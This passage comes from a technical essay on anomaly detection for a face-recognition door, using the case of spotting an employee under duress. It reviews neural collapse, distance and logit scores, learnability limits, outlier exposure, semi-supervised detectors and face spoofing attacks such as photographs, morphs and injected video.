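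Collapse is good for naming people, but it can erase what a within-class detector needs. Suppose a network has only two features. One helps to identify people and varies among Alice's normal pictures with a standard deviation of 2. The other responds to expression and has a standard deviation of 0.1, because she nearly always looks calm at the door. Her class mean is (0, 0), and a picture of her in fear has the features (2, 0.5). Its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is

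$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{2}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^2}=\sqrt{26}\approx 5.1$$

If both features follow bell curves, 95 percent of her normal pictures lie within a distance of about 2.4, so the detector easily flags this picture.

Now suppose training shrinks the effect of fear on the second feature a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 0.005, while unrelated noise keeps the spread at 0.1. The distance becomes

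$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{2}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.005}{0.1}\right)^2}\approx 1.0$$

About 61 percent of Alice's normal pictures are further from the mean than the picture of her afraid. The network still identifies her, but the detector has lost nearly all evidence of her fear.

Shrinking the displacement would do no harm if the noise shrank equally, because the Mahalanobis distance measures displacement relative to spread. With a spread of 0.001, the distance would still be 5.1. But detectors often add a small constant to the variances to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Adding 0.01 to both variances here would bring the distance back down to 1.0.

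The hundredfold reduction is invented, and real networks may keep more. In an AIhub interview about the discovery, *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers say that collapse also occurs on test data, "but at a much slower rate". *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training data but reports that it does not occur on test data for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A new picture of Alice is test data, so its features may well keep some trace of her expression.

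Face networks also differ from these classifiers in the angles between their class means. Equal angles between $C$ class means require at least $C-1$ features, so, as Kim and Yoon point out, a transformer with 768 features can't achieve them for 1,000 classes. Neither can a face network that outputs 512 features and is trained on many thousands of people. The features of each person's pictures can still cluster together, and many face networks train with losses designed to make them do so.

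### The wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that post-hoc detectors fail to test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based scores instead test whether the input's features are atypical, and logit-based scores test whether the predicted label is uncertain.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to separate airplanes, cats and trucks, and dogs served as the anomalies. The network was 95 percent accurate on its three classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537.

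They also estimated how much a better distance measure could help. For four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, on the features of both normal images and anomalies. The oracle had examples of anomalies that real detectors lack, but it still could not cleanly separate the harder anomalies from normal images. Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. When the researchers used the anomalies to choose which combinations of features to keep, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But combinations chosen for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance which anomalies to look for.

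Logit-based scores mistook some normal images for anomalies and missed some real anomalies. Photographs containing several objects are normal for ImageNet, but the classifier gives them no single label with high confidence, and the AUROC for telling them from real anomalies was only about 0.6. The classifier labeled striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, so confidently that detection was no better than chance. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of the normal images also accepted more than 60 percent of the anomalies on average.

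Larger networks reduce these errors slowly. Even with DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of more than 5 percent on the hardest comparison. Measuring how much several networks disagree doesn't solve the problem either, because their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the right classifier. That uncertainty should shrink as normal training data accumulates, even though the anomalies remain just as anomalous.

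The benchmark results show that atypical features are often a useful clue that an input comes from outside the classes, but Li and colleagues are right that these scores carry no guarantee. Their objection is stronger in Alice's case, because training encourages a face network to discard expression, whereas the airplane-cat-truck network's training just didn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs.

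A company considering a post-hoc score could first run a cheap test based on the oracle. It could photograph volunteers looking calm and acting afraid, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of feature vectors. If the classifier fails on new volunteers, a distance score on the same features is unlikely to work. If it succeeds, the features differ between the acted expressions, but an unsupervised score might still fail to detect that difference.

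### Networks that have seen one kind of picture

Most of these experiments used varied collections of photographs, but a door camera produces one kind of picture. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained classifiers on eight such single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and yoga poses. They split the covariance of the features into two parts:

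$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{\text{between}}+\Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

The means of $C$ classes differ along at most $C-1$ directions. With 50 employees and 2,048 features, that leaves at least 1,999 directions along which the employees' average features do not differ. Properties shared by all the training pictures, such as the microscope or camera used, also don't help separate the classes, so training does not favor preserving them. In six of the eight datasets, the number of directions with substantial variation was close to the number of classes.

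Researchers have proved that distance and logit scores become insensitive to unusual inputs when two conditions hold, a failure they call domain-sensitivity collapse. Unusual inputs must look normal in the feature directions that separate classes, and the network must shrink all other directions for normal and unusual inputs alike. The collapse was largely absent in the two datasets with the most varied pictures within each class. A network trained on faces in many poses and lighting conditions might therefore keep more information than one trained on uniform portraits.

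Their remedy, teacher-guided training, borrows features from DINOv2, whose weights stay frozen. For each training picture, they take DINOv2's feature vector $u(x)$, subtract the overall mean $\mu$, and remove the directions that separate the classes:

$$u_{\text{dom}}(x)=(I-P_{\text{cls}})(u(x)-\mu)$$

where $P_{\text{cls}}$ projects onto the class-separating directions. An extra output layer then has to predict this remainder from the new network's own features, so the features must retain more than class differences. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus one minus the cosine of the angle between the prediction and the target. After training, the developer discards both DINOv2 and the extra layer.

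The networks were tested on images from unrelated domains and on held-out classes from the same domain as the training classes. The table gives a Mahalanobis detector's false-alarm rate when it catches 95 percent of the anomalies.

| Features | Unrelated domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
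| DINOv2 alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Classification accuracy mostly improved or stayed within 0.1 percentage points, though it fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses. Yang, Kar and colleagues describe detection within a single domain as largely unsolved, which seems fair when catching 95 percent of pictures from unseen classes means flagging more than half the normal ones. They also found that adapting DINOv2 to one domain by ordinary training makes its features collapse again. A company that tunes a general network to its own staff could therefore lose the rich features it started with.

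The remedy is relevant to Alice because the remainder $u_{\text{dom}}$ describes how pictures vary within a class. For faces, it would probably include expression along with lighting, pose and haircuts, so restoring it would also bring back the false alarms. The experiments included neither faces nor anomalous members of the trained classes.

### A trained class in the anomaly set

How researchers choose the anomalies can also make benchmark scores misleading. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, for a detector tested on scanned documents. The anomaly class, "Memo", was one the network had been trained to recognise, and the training memos were among the examples that defined "normal". Given those examples, the detector was right to rank new memos as more normal than the other documents, but the benchmark counted this as failure.

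Balachandran then deleted the memos and retrained the network. The AUROC rose to 0.911, and a plain Mahalanobis detector's rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The correction also worked on a collection of newsgroup posts.

When this mistake is present, a classifier trained with labels separates the supposed anomalies almost perfectly, while every detector trained on normal examples alone does badly. In a test with known answers, checking for this pattern flagged 18 of 20 contaminated set-ups and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean ones. Among 24 standard benchmark pairings, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to difficulty rather than contamination. The finding therefore doesn't undermine the standard benchmarks, but they can have a different fault. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues reported in 2023 that in some ImageNet anomaly sets, more than half of the images contain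 objects from the normal classes.

The memo error shows that these detectors score members of a known class as normal. The memos were ordinary, so the error did not test anomalous members, but the detectors would tend to give a frightened Alice a low anomaly score for the same reason.

Even on the clean set-ups, no detector without labels matched a linear classifier trained with labels, which detected the anomaly signal with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. So even if a face network's features contain a trace of fear, a detector trained only on calm pictures may fail to find the direction that encodes it.

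### Collapse as an advantage

Several detectors put neural collapse to good use. If normal feature vectors follow a strict geometry, an input that breaks it is suspicious. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, measure how closely an input's feature vector, after subtracting the overall mean $\mu_G$, points along the weight vector $w_c$ of the predicted class:

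$$\frac{(\varphi(x)-\mu_G)\cdot w_c}{\|\varphi(x)-\mu_G\|}+\alpha\|\varphi(x)\|_1$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, increases with the length of the feature vector, which tends to be short for inputs from unseen classes. A low total indicates an anomaly. The method doesn't require full collapse. Partway through training on CIFAR-10, it detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.913 for the maximum softmax probability.

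Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, observed that as training proceeds, the average feature vector of unseen classes becomes nearly perpendicular to the means of the known ones. Their score is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the normal data:

$$\frac{\|P\varphi(x)\|}{\|\varphi(x)\|}$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions. A normal vector of length 10 might keep 9.9 of it, for a score of 0.99, while one from an unseen class might keep 6, for a score of 0.6.

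MahaVar, a method by Kim and Yoon, uses the variance of an input's squared distances to all the class means. In a collapsed network, a normal input is close to one mean and far from the rest. Squared distances of 1, 25 and 25 have a variance of 128, while 16, 20 and 18, typical of an input that fits no class, have a variance of about 2.7. MahaVar subtracts the distance to the nearest mean from a multiple of this variance, and a low result indicates an anomaly. The variance alone gave an AUROC of only 0.60 on ImageNet, so it serves as a supplement to the nearest-mean distance.

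In a 2023 paper, Jarrod Haas and colleagues linked collapse to better detection. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite the paper correctly, but Yang, Kar and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse harms detection. The results on single-domain data can still be correct, because the effect depends on where unusual inputs end up. Collapse helps detection if they land away from the tight clusters and hurts it if the network squeezes them into the clusters too.

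The same geometry makes anomalous members harder to detect. If the recogniser works as intended, it maps a frightened picture of Alice close to her class mean. The picture's feature vector then points along Alice's weight vector, lies in the main directions of the normal data, and is near one mean and far from the others, so all three methods score it as an excellent example of Alice. In the extreme case, where the frightened and calm pictures have identical feature vectors, any score calculated from those vectors is also identical, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A detector can therefore get better at rejecting strangers, cats and house numbers without getting any better at detecting duress.

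Earlier layers may keep more, since the collapse Papyan and colleagues described concerns the layer just before the output. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, record the normal range of each neuron in many layers and count how many neurons fall outside their range for a new input. With 17,664 neurons from an ImageNet network, the AUROC was 0.99 for optical illusions involving animals and 0.96 for astronomy images. Both tests differ greatly from detecting wider eyes on a familiar face. Hinkamp and colleagues caution that a classifier's task may not align with the anomalies of interest. Even if some early neurons respond to wide eyes, a simple count would give each of them no more weight than each of the thousands that respond to the light, the background or a new scarf.

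## Telling a detector which differences matter

A detector trained only on ordinary logins may not separate Alice's first look of terror from her first laugh unless developers supply information about which differences matter. They can do this with examples of anomalies, labels for facial movements or a description in words. Each method relies on an assumption about what the real anomalies will look like.

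### Why normal examples are not enough

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat detection as a statistical test on a single input. Suppose a detector knows the normal distribution $P$ exactly and reduces each input to a score $s(x)$. They prove that for any such score there are anomaly distributions $Q$, different from $P$, for which

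$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}(s(x)>t)=\Pr_{x\sim P}(s(x)>t)\quad\text{for every threshold } t$$

The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing.

For example, suppose the score is the width of Alice's eyes, which is unrelated to whether she glances over her shoulder. She glances back in 1 percent of her normal logins and in every login when the man is behind her. His presence doesn't change the distribution of eye widths, so the AUROC is 0.5. A detector of glances would catch every coerced login at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but it would be useless if coercion widened her eyes and left her glances unchanged.

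The proof assumes only that different inputs can share a score, which is nearly always true when a detector reduces a picture of thousands of pixels to one number. It rules out a detector that works against every anomaly, though it doesn't show that real anomalies are the kind a detector would miss. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers must specify which anomalies they mean. If they specify $Q$ correctly, the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, which Le Lan and Dinh also recommend, gives the highest possible detection rate at any false-alarm rate. When normal inputs and anomalies overlap, a wrong model of the normal data can beat a perfect one if its errors happen to bring its density closer to this ratio.

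Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether a detector approaches the best possible one as the number of normal examples grows. They call detection learnable if some training algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R_D(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

Here $S$ is a training set of $n$ normal examples, $A(S)$ is the detector the algorithm produces from $S$, and $H$ is the set of detectors the algorithm can choose from. $R_D(h)$ is the average error of detector $h$ in situation $D$, which consists of a normal distribution, an anomaly distribution and the share of anomalies. The same bound $\epsilon(n)$ has to hold for every situation under consideration. If every possible situation is under consideration, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial $H$.

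Overlap between normal inputs and anomalies is one cause. Write $\alpha$ for the share of anomalies. Fang and colleagues show that learnability requires

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on normal inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ the error on anomalies. Suppose Alice looks tense in 10 percent of normal logins and 70 percent of coerced ones. A detector that never raises an alarm makes no errors on normal logins, and one that always does makes none on coerced logins, so the right-hand side is zero. But with $\alpha=0.5$, the best detector raises an alarm at tense faces and has an error of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.2.

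The condition fails because the best detector depends on $\alpha$. In this example, never raising an alarm is best when $\alpha$ is below 0.125, and always raising one is best when $\alpha$ is above 0.75. The training set contains only normal logins, so it doesn't depend on $\alpha$, and no algorithm can use it to determine which detector is best.

An operator can avoid this problem by fixing a false-alarm rate instead of minimising the average error, but that doesn't restore a general guarantee. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Normal logins alone don't show whether a detector should rank tense faces as more anomalous. It should if coerced people look tense, but perhaps it should do the opposite if they freeze.

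Calling a problem "not learnable" means only that no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best detector in every situation considered. A detector can still be useful in one of those situations. Even when a problem is learnable, the best detector may perform poorly.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection can be unlearnable even when no input could be both normal and anomalous. But it becomes learnable if every anomaly is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every normal input. The detector then accepts any input within $\tau$ of a normal training example and flags the rest. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as normal examples accumulate.

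This rule works on the earlier example of Alice's six pictures from different months, described by eye width and light. With $\tau=1.5$, it flags the frightened picture at (7, 4), whose nearest neighbour is 2 units away, and accepts the sunlit one at (4, 7), whose nearest neighbour is 1 unit away. It needs no examples of fear, but someone had to choose those two features and assume that every coerced picture would lie more than 1.5 units from every normal one. That assumption is false if Alice looks calm while being coerced.

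### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a classifier on its usual classes together with a large, varied collection of other images. For a classifier with $K$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}[-\log p_y(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

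The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the classifier assigns an outlier $x'$ the same probability for every class, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (0.5 for images). If an outlier gets probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the second term's average is 2.40. With equal probabilities of one third, it would be 1.10.

The test anomalies came from different collections than the training outliers. The table gives results for the maximum softmax probability.

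| Known classes | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms at 95% detection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Training on some outliers helped with unseen ones. *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that trains with rhinos and telephones as outliers and also becomes less confident about emojis and airplanes. The method also reduced the likelihood failure of density models, raising the AUROC of one model trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.158 to 0.758 for detecting house numbers.

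Variety among the outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers from 30 classes of CIFAR-100 worked better than outliers from 10, but using more than 50 classes barely helped. On the simpler task of separating one normal class from everything else, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) beat the best earlier results on ImageNet with only 256 random outliers. A single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 0.793, although a developer would have to know which one to choose.

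In these successes, the anomalies showed a different kind of object from the normal images. Liznerski and colleagues found that random photographs were uninformative as outliers on MVTec AD, the collection of flawless and defective products. A picture of a telephone doesn't help a network notice a scratch on a screw, and it probably wouldn't help a network notice fear on Alice's face. The outliers for her detector should be faces with many different expressions.

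Those faces shouldn't go into the door's identity classifier as outliers, because training on them that way would make it less confident when identifying frightened people. A separate network could learn to distinguish those faces from ordinary logins, but both sets of images would have to come from the same kind of camera. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a network may otherwise learn an easy cue that separates its training sets instead of the intended difference.

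### Synthetic anomalies

A developer without suitable outliers can make some, but a detector trained on them may not learn to recognise other anomalies. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new anomalies. Images from a generative network raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, whereas real, varied images raised it to 0.972. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that training with altered copies of normal images fails for certain kinds of anomaly.

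Synthetic anomalies are more promising when the developer knows roughly what the real ones look like. Several leading methods for MVTec AD have used synthetic anomalies. For the door, editing software could widen the eyes in Alice's ordinary pictures while keeping the rest of her face, the camera and the light the same. The network might then learn to detect traces of the editing instead of wide eyes. To prevent this, the developer could use the same software to add smiles to other pictures and label those as normal.

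### A few labelled anomalies

Deep SAD, from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extends Deep SVDD, the method that pulls normal examples towards a fixed centre $c$. It adds $m$ labelled examples $\tilde x_j$ to the $n$ unlabelled ones, with $\tilde y_j=+1$ for normal and $-1$ for anomalous. Apart from the usual penalty on large weights, the loss is

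$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\varphi(x_i)-c\|^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\|\varphi(\tilde x_j)-c\|^2\right)^{\tilde y_j}$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the labelled examples. For an anomaly, the exponent of −1 turns the squared distance upside down. At a squared distance of 4, a labelled normal example contributes 4 to the sum and a labelled anomaly contributes 0.25. Training therefore pushes known anomalies away from the centre, but it doesn't require them to resemble one another.

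In the main experiment, one class of CIFAR-10 was normal and the other nine were anomalous. The labelled anomalies came from only one of those nine classes, so the other eight were new to the detector at test time.

| Labelled share of the training data | Deep SAD, AUROC | Ordinary classifier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.609 | – |
| 1% | 0.726 | 0.556 |
| 5% | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| 10% | 0.798 | 0.677 |
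| 20% | 0.819 | 0.805 |

One percent is about 50 labelled anomalies alongside 5,000 normal images. Most of the 0.117 gain must come from better detection of kinds of anomaly that Deep SAD hadn't seen. The kind it had seen makes up a ninth of the test anomalies, so detecting that kind perfectly would have added at most 0.043 to the average. With so few labels, an ordinary classifier did worse than Deep SAD did with no labels, because it mainly learned to recognise the anomalies it had been shown.

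Labelling more kinds of anomaly improved detection further, raising the AUROC from 0.718 with one kind to 0.804 with five when 10 percent of the unlabelled data was anomalous. Anomalies hidden in the unlabelled data made detection worse, as unreported coerced logins in Alice's records would. With 5 percent of the data labelled, the AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.685 as the anomalous share of the unlabelled data rose from zero to 20 percent.

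Labelling one kind of anomaly can make a detector worse at finding others, and an average can hide the loss. Ruff and colleagues' recommendation to use labelled information whenever some is available is therefore too strong. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared Deep SVDD with Deep SAD on one kind of anomaly at a time. On data about the misuse of cellular radio frequencies, labelling one kind of misuse raised the detection rate for that kind and a similar one from almost 0 to more than 93 percent, but lowered the rate for two dissimilar kinds by over 50 percent.

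The damage was worst when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data. When pictures of tops were the normal class and shirts were the labelled anomaly, Deep SAD got better at detecting pullovers but no better, or much worse, at detecting boots and other dissimilar items. Labelled sneakers, which look nothing like tops, improved detection of sandals, boots and bags and left the other classes roughly unchanged. Labelling both shirts and sneakers helped with most classes but still reduced detection of trousers.

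A picture of Alice when she is frightened looks much like one of her when she is calm, so her case resembles the shirts more than the sneakers. A detector trained on a few wide-eyed faces might get better at finding wide eyes but worse at finding a clenched jaw.

An ordinary classifier is even more prone to this problem. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), the normal images were red digits and the digit one in any colour. A classifier trained on only some kinds of anomaly, such as blue digits, had an AUROC of 0.75 when tested on all kinds, compared with 0.98 for one trained with outlier exposure.

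### An output for expression

Instead of labelling whole logins as normal or anomalous, a developer can label the attribute that matters. A network with two outputs could name the person with one and describe the expression with the other, using the loss

$$L=-\log p(\text{identity}\mid x)-\beta\log q(\text{expression}\mid x)$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second task. Both outputs use the same feature vector, so erasing expression from it, as neural collapse tends to do, would now raise the loss. The expression labels can come from people who have never used the door.

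Action units, the small muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System, would be better labels than emotions. An annotator can often see whether an upper eyelid is raised without knowing how the person feels, so this stage doesn't depend on the disputed link between fear and facial expression. But the network keeps only what its labels cover, so if they describe eyelids and lips, it could lose a change in skin colour or an unusual direction of gaze.

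The two tasks also conflict, because the identity output works best if two pictures of Alice have similar features whatever her expression. Using two separate networks, or splitting one network well before its last layer, avoids the conflict but requires some extra computation.

### Describing the anomaly in words

A vision-language model may need no examples from the door at all. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, converts both into vectors and makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. Liznerski and colleagues compare an image $x$ with the texts "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". If $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ are its similarities to the two, the anomaly score is

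$$s(x)=\frac{e^{100a_2(x)}}{e^{100a_1(x)}+e^{100a_2(x)}}$$

Similarities of 0.27 and 0.25 give a score of 0.12. If the first drops to 0.24, the score rises to 0.73. This method beat the earlier results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without any training images for the task, though the anomalies were again different kinds of object. CLIP's huge training set may also have contained things that were treated as anomalies in the test.

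A developer could replace the two texts with "a photo of a calm person" and "a photo of a frightened person". This assumes that CLIP's vectors encode the difference between calm and frightened faces, and that coerced people look like the people described as frightened in its training captions. Small differences in similarity have a large effect on the score, so the developer would need to check the scores for ordinary logins from the actual camera.

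Newer multimodal models can answer questions about a picture. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests 20 of them on facial expressions. They include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both now have successors. Even for the best models, results on such tests are little evidence of how well they detect duress. Some expression datasets consist of posed faces, and others of web photographs that annotators labeled with an emotion, so a high score shows only that a model's answers match those labels.

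These models might be more useful for describing the scene. Whether a second person is standing within arm's reach is a more objective question than whether Alice is afraid. A camera facing her still wouldn't show a knife hidden behind her. It would be safer to ask about the face and the surroundings separately, with a crop of each, because context can bias how a model interprets signs of stress, as it seems to have done in Almehmadi's experiment.

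### A design for Alice's door

A duress detector could combine several of these methods. The design below is a sketch, and its numbers are invented.

The first part is a network, separate from the recogniser, that measures movements of the eyelids, brows and lips. It learns from many people's faces, labelled with action units and seen in varied light and at varied angles. This part works only if duress changes at least one of the movements it measures and the measurements remain accurate on the door's camera.

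Next, the system compares each measurement $a_k$ with Alice's own record:

$$z_k=\frac{a_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ is her usual value and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation. For a new employee, the system can start from the company average and move towards her own average as records accumulate. If it gives the company average the weight of 10 logins, and the gap between the eyelids averages 10 mm for the company and 9 mm for Alice, her baseline is 9.67 mm after 5 logins and 9.09 mm after 100. The baseline assumes that nearly all her past logins were free of coercion. It should also adapt slowly, or a threat repeated every morning would soon count as normal.

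A second camera with a wider view supplies the context. The system uses the hour and the light only to adjust its prediction of how an employee's face will look, but it treats a person standing very close to her as a possible sign of duress in itself. This assumes that the attacker is in view and that employees don't usually enter close together.

The last part is a small labelled set, which could come from role-play of the kind suggested earlier, with an actor who threatens volunteers and tells them to look normal. The volunteers should also laugh during some logins, and the actor should stand nearby during some of the calm ones, so that his presence alone doesn't identify the threatening ones. With perhaps 30 volunteers, the developer should fit only a handful of weights. Suppose the result is

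$$s=z_{\text{eyelids}}-0.5\,z_{\text{smile}}+2\,c$$

where $c$ is 1 if someone is standing very close and 0 otherwise. The table compares this score with a general one, $\sqrt{z_{\text{eyelids}}^2+z_{\text{smile}}^2}$, which uses no labelled anomalies.

| Login | Eyelids | Smile | Person close | General score | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid, man behind her | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
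| Afraid, man out of view | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Startled by a slammed door, alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Laughing, alone | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5.1 | −3.5 |
| Calm, colleague behind her | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Calm, man behind her | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The general score ranks the laugh above the fear, and the trained score corrects this. With a threshold of 5, the trained score raises an alarm only in the first case. It misses Alice when the man stays out of view, because her picture then looks the same as one in which a slammed door startled her. Lowering the threshold enough to catch her would also raise an alarm when a slammed door startles her.

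Labelled anomalies can make a detector worse at finding other kinds, so it would be sensible to keep the general score as well, with its own high threshold. The laugh would fall below a threshold of 6, but a very unusual expression that no volunteer had acted out would still exceed it. If each score has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent on ordinary logins, together they have a rate of at most 1 percent.

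The developer should test the system on people whose recordings were not used in training, and on kinds of threat missing from the labelled set. For example, if the labelled set contains only threats from behind, the test could include a threat by telephone. The developer should compare the detection rate for each kind with and without the labelled data, at the same false-alarm rate, since an overall average could hide the sort of loss that Ye and colleagues found.

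No choice of weights can separate the last two rows of the table, because their measurements are identical. To tell them apart, the system would need information that the man is not a colleague, or a signal from Alice herself.

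## Photographs, masks, morphs and injected video

Researchers have tens of thousands of pictures of people trying to deceive face recognition systems, but almost no recordings of coerced logins. They have therefore measured these attempts at deception more thoroughly than any other kind of anomaly within a face class.

### In front of the camera and behind it

Ngan and colleagues use the ISO/IEC definition of a presentation attack, which is presenting an object or a person's own bodily traits to a biometric sensor in a way intended to interfere with the system's policy. An impersonation attack can use a photograph or mask of Alice, or a video of her on a tablet. In an evasion attack, the person tries to avoid being recognised. In *Facing the Facts to Keep Our Biometrics Secure*, Ngan describes making herself up as a television character, with a wig and a fake moustache, after which her phone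 would not unlock. Evasion matters for watchlists but does not help a stranger get through Alice's door.

A photograph of Alice matches because it shows her face. The only signs that she isn't there may be glare from the paper or the grid of a screen, and these have little effect on the recogniser.

A morph, or blend of faces, is dangerous mainly because it can let two people use one passport, according to Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. In a simplified example, suppose a system measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two templates and accepts anything above 0.4. The templates of two unrelated people are roughly perpendicular, so their similarity is about 0 and they don't match. If the morph's template falls halfway between theirs, it is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to each is 0.71 and both people match. A threshold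 above 0.71 would stop this, but it would probably also reject many genuine pictures of the same person taken in poor light.

The trade publication Biometric Update reported in 2026, in *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, that leading developers' face recognition algorithms miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years earlier but are hardly less vulnerable to morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both people blended into them, at a threshold where one in 10,000 comparisons between different people produces a false match. One likely reason the algorithms remain vulnerable is that this threshold depends on the similarity scores they give to pictures of different people, so it doesn't rise when they get better at matching two pictures of the same person.

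In an injection attack, software inserts the false picture into the video feed instead of someone showing it to the camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025), which concerns remote logins by face, describes two versions. In one, software posing as a camera sends prepared pictures or video of the legitimate user. In the other, a real camera films the impostor, and software swaps in the user's face before passing the video on. An injected recording of Alice can be unaltered, so that every frame is normal for her. The anomaly is then in how the video reached the system, and detecting it requires information about the device or a request for a response that an old recording can't contain.

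### Missed attacks and false alarms

The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 has its own names for a detector's two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine, which is one minus the detection rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks, which is the false-alarm rate.

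Suppose a test includes 1,000 genuine logins, 100 printed photographs and 100 masks. The detector flags 20 of the genuine logins and accepts 1 photograph and 15 masks. The BPCER is 2 percent, and the APCER is 1 percent for photographs and 15 percent for masks. Pooling the attacks would give an APCER of 8 percent, which is wrong for both kinds and would change if the test used more photographs. Ngan and colleagues therefore report each kind separately. They also fix one error rate at 1 percent and report the other, since the operators of a busy border gate can tolerate few false alarms, while a bank may care more about missed fraud.

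Academic papers often give a single figure instead. The average classification error rate (ACER) is the mean of APCER and BPCER, or 5 percent in this example if the attacks are pooled. The half total error rate (HTER) is the mean of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The equal error rate is the value of these two rates at the threshold where they are equal. A detector that guesses at random scores about 50 percent on all three.

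### Learning the attacks or learning the faces

A developer can train a classifier on genuine pictures and known attacks, or a one-class detector on genuine pictures only. Arashloo and Kittler (2018), in *On the Use of Client-Specific Information for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, argue for the second approach. Attacks vary so much that a boundary around them is hard to learn, examples take a lot of work to collect, and no collection can cover attacks not yet invented. A one-class detector avoids these problems, and its developer can add genuine pictures without unbalancing the training data.

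A detector can learn from known attacks which differences matter, and an impostor is quite likely to try a familiar attack, such as using a photograph on a phone.

Arashloo and Kittler tested one-class detectors on Replay-Attack, a collection of videos of 50 people. The attacks are printed photographs, and photographs or videos shown on a phone or tablet. They cropped each video to the face and took feature vectors from two existing networks, GoogLeNet, which recognises objects, and VGGFace, which recognises people. They compared a single detector for everyone with client-specific detectors, each fitted to one person's enrolment videos from a separate session. They used no attacks in training. The table gives the HTER per video, with the threshold set on people outside the test.

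| Detector | Features | One model for everyone | One model per person |
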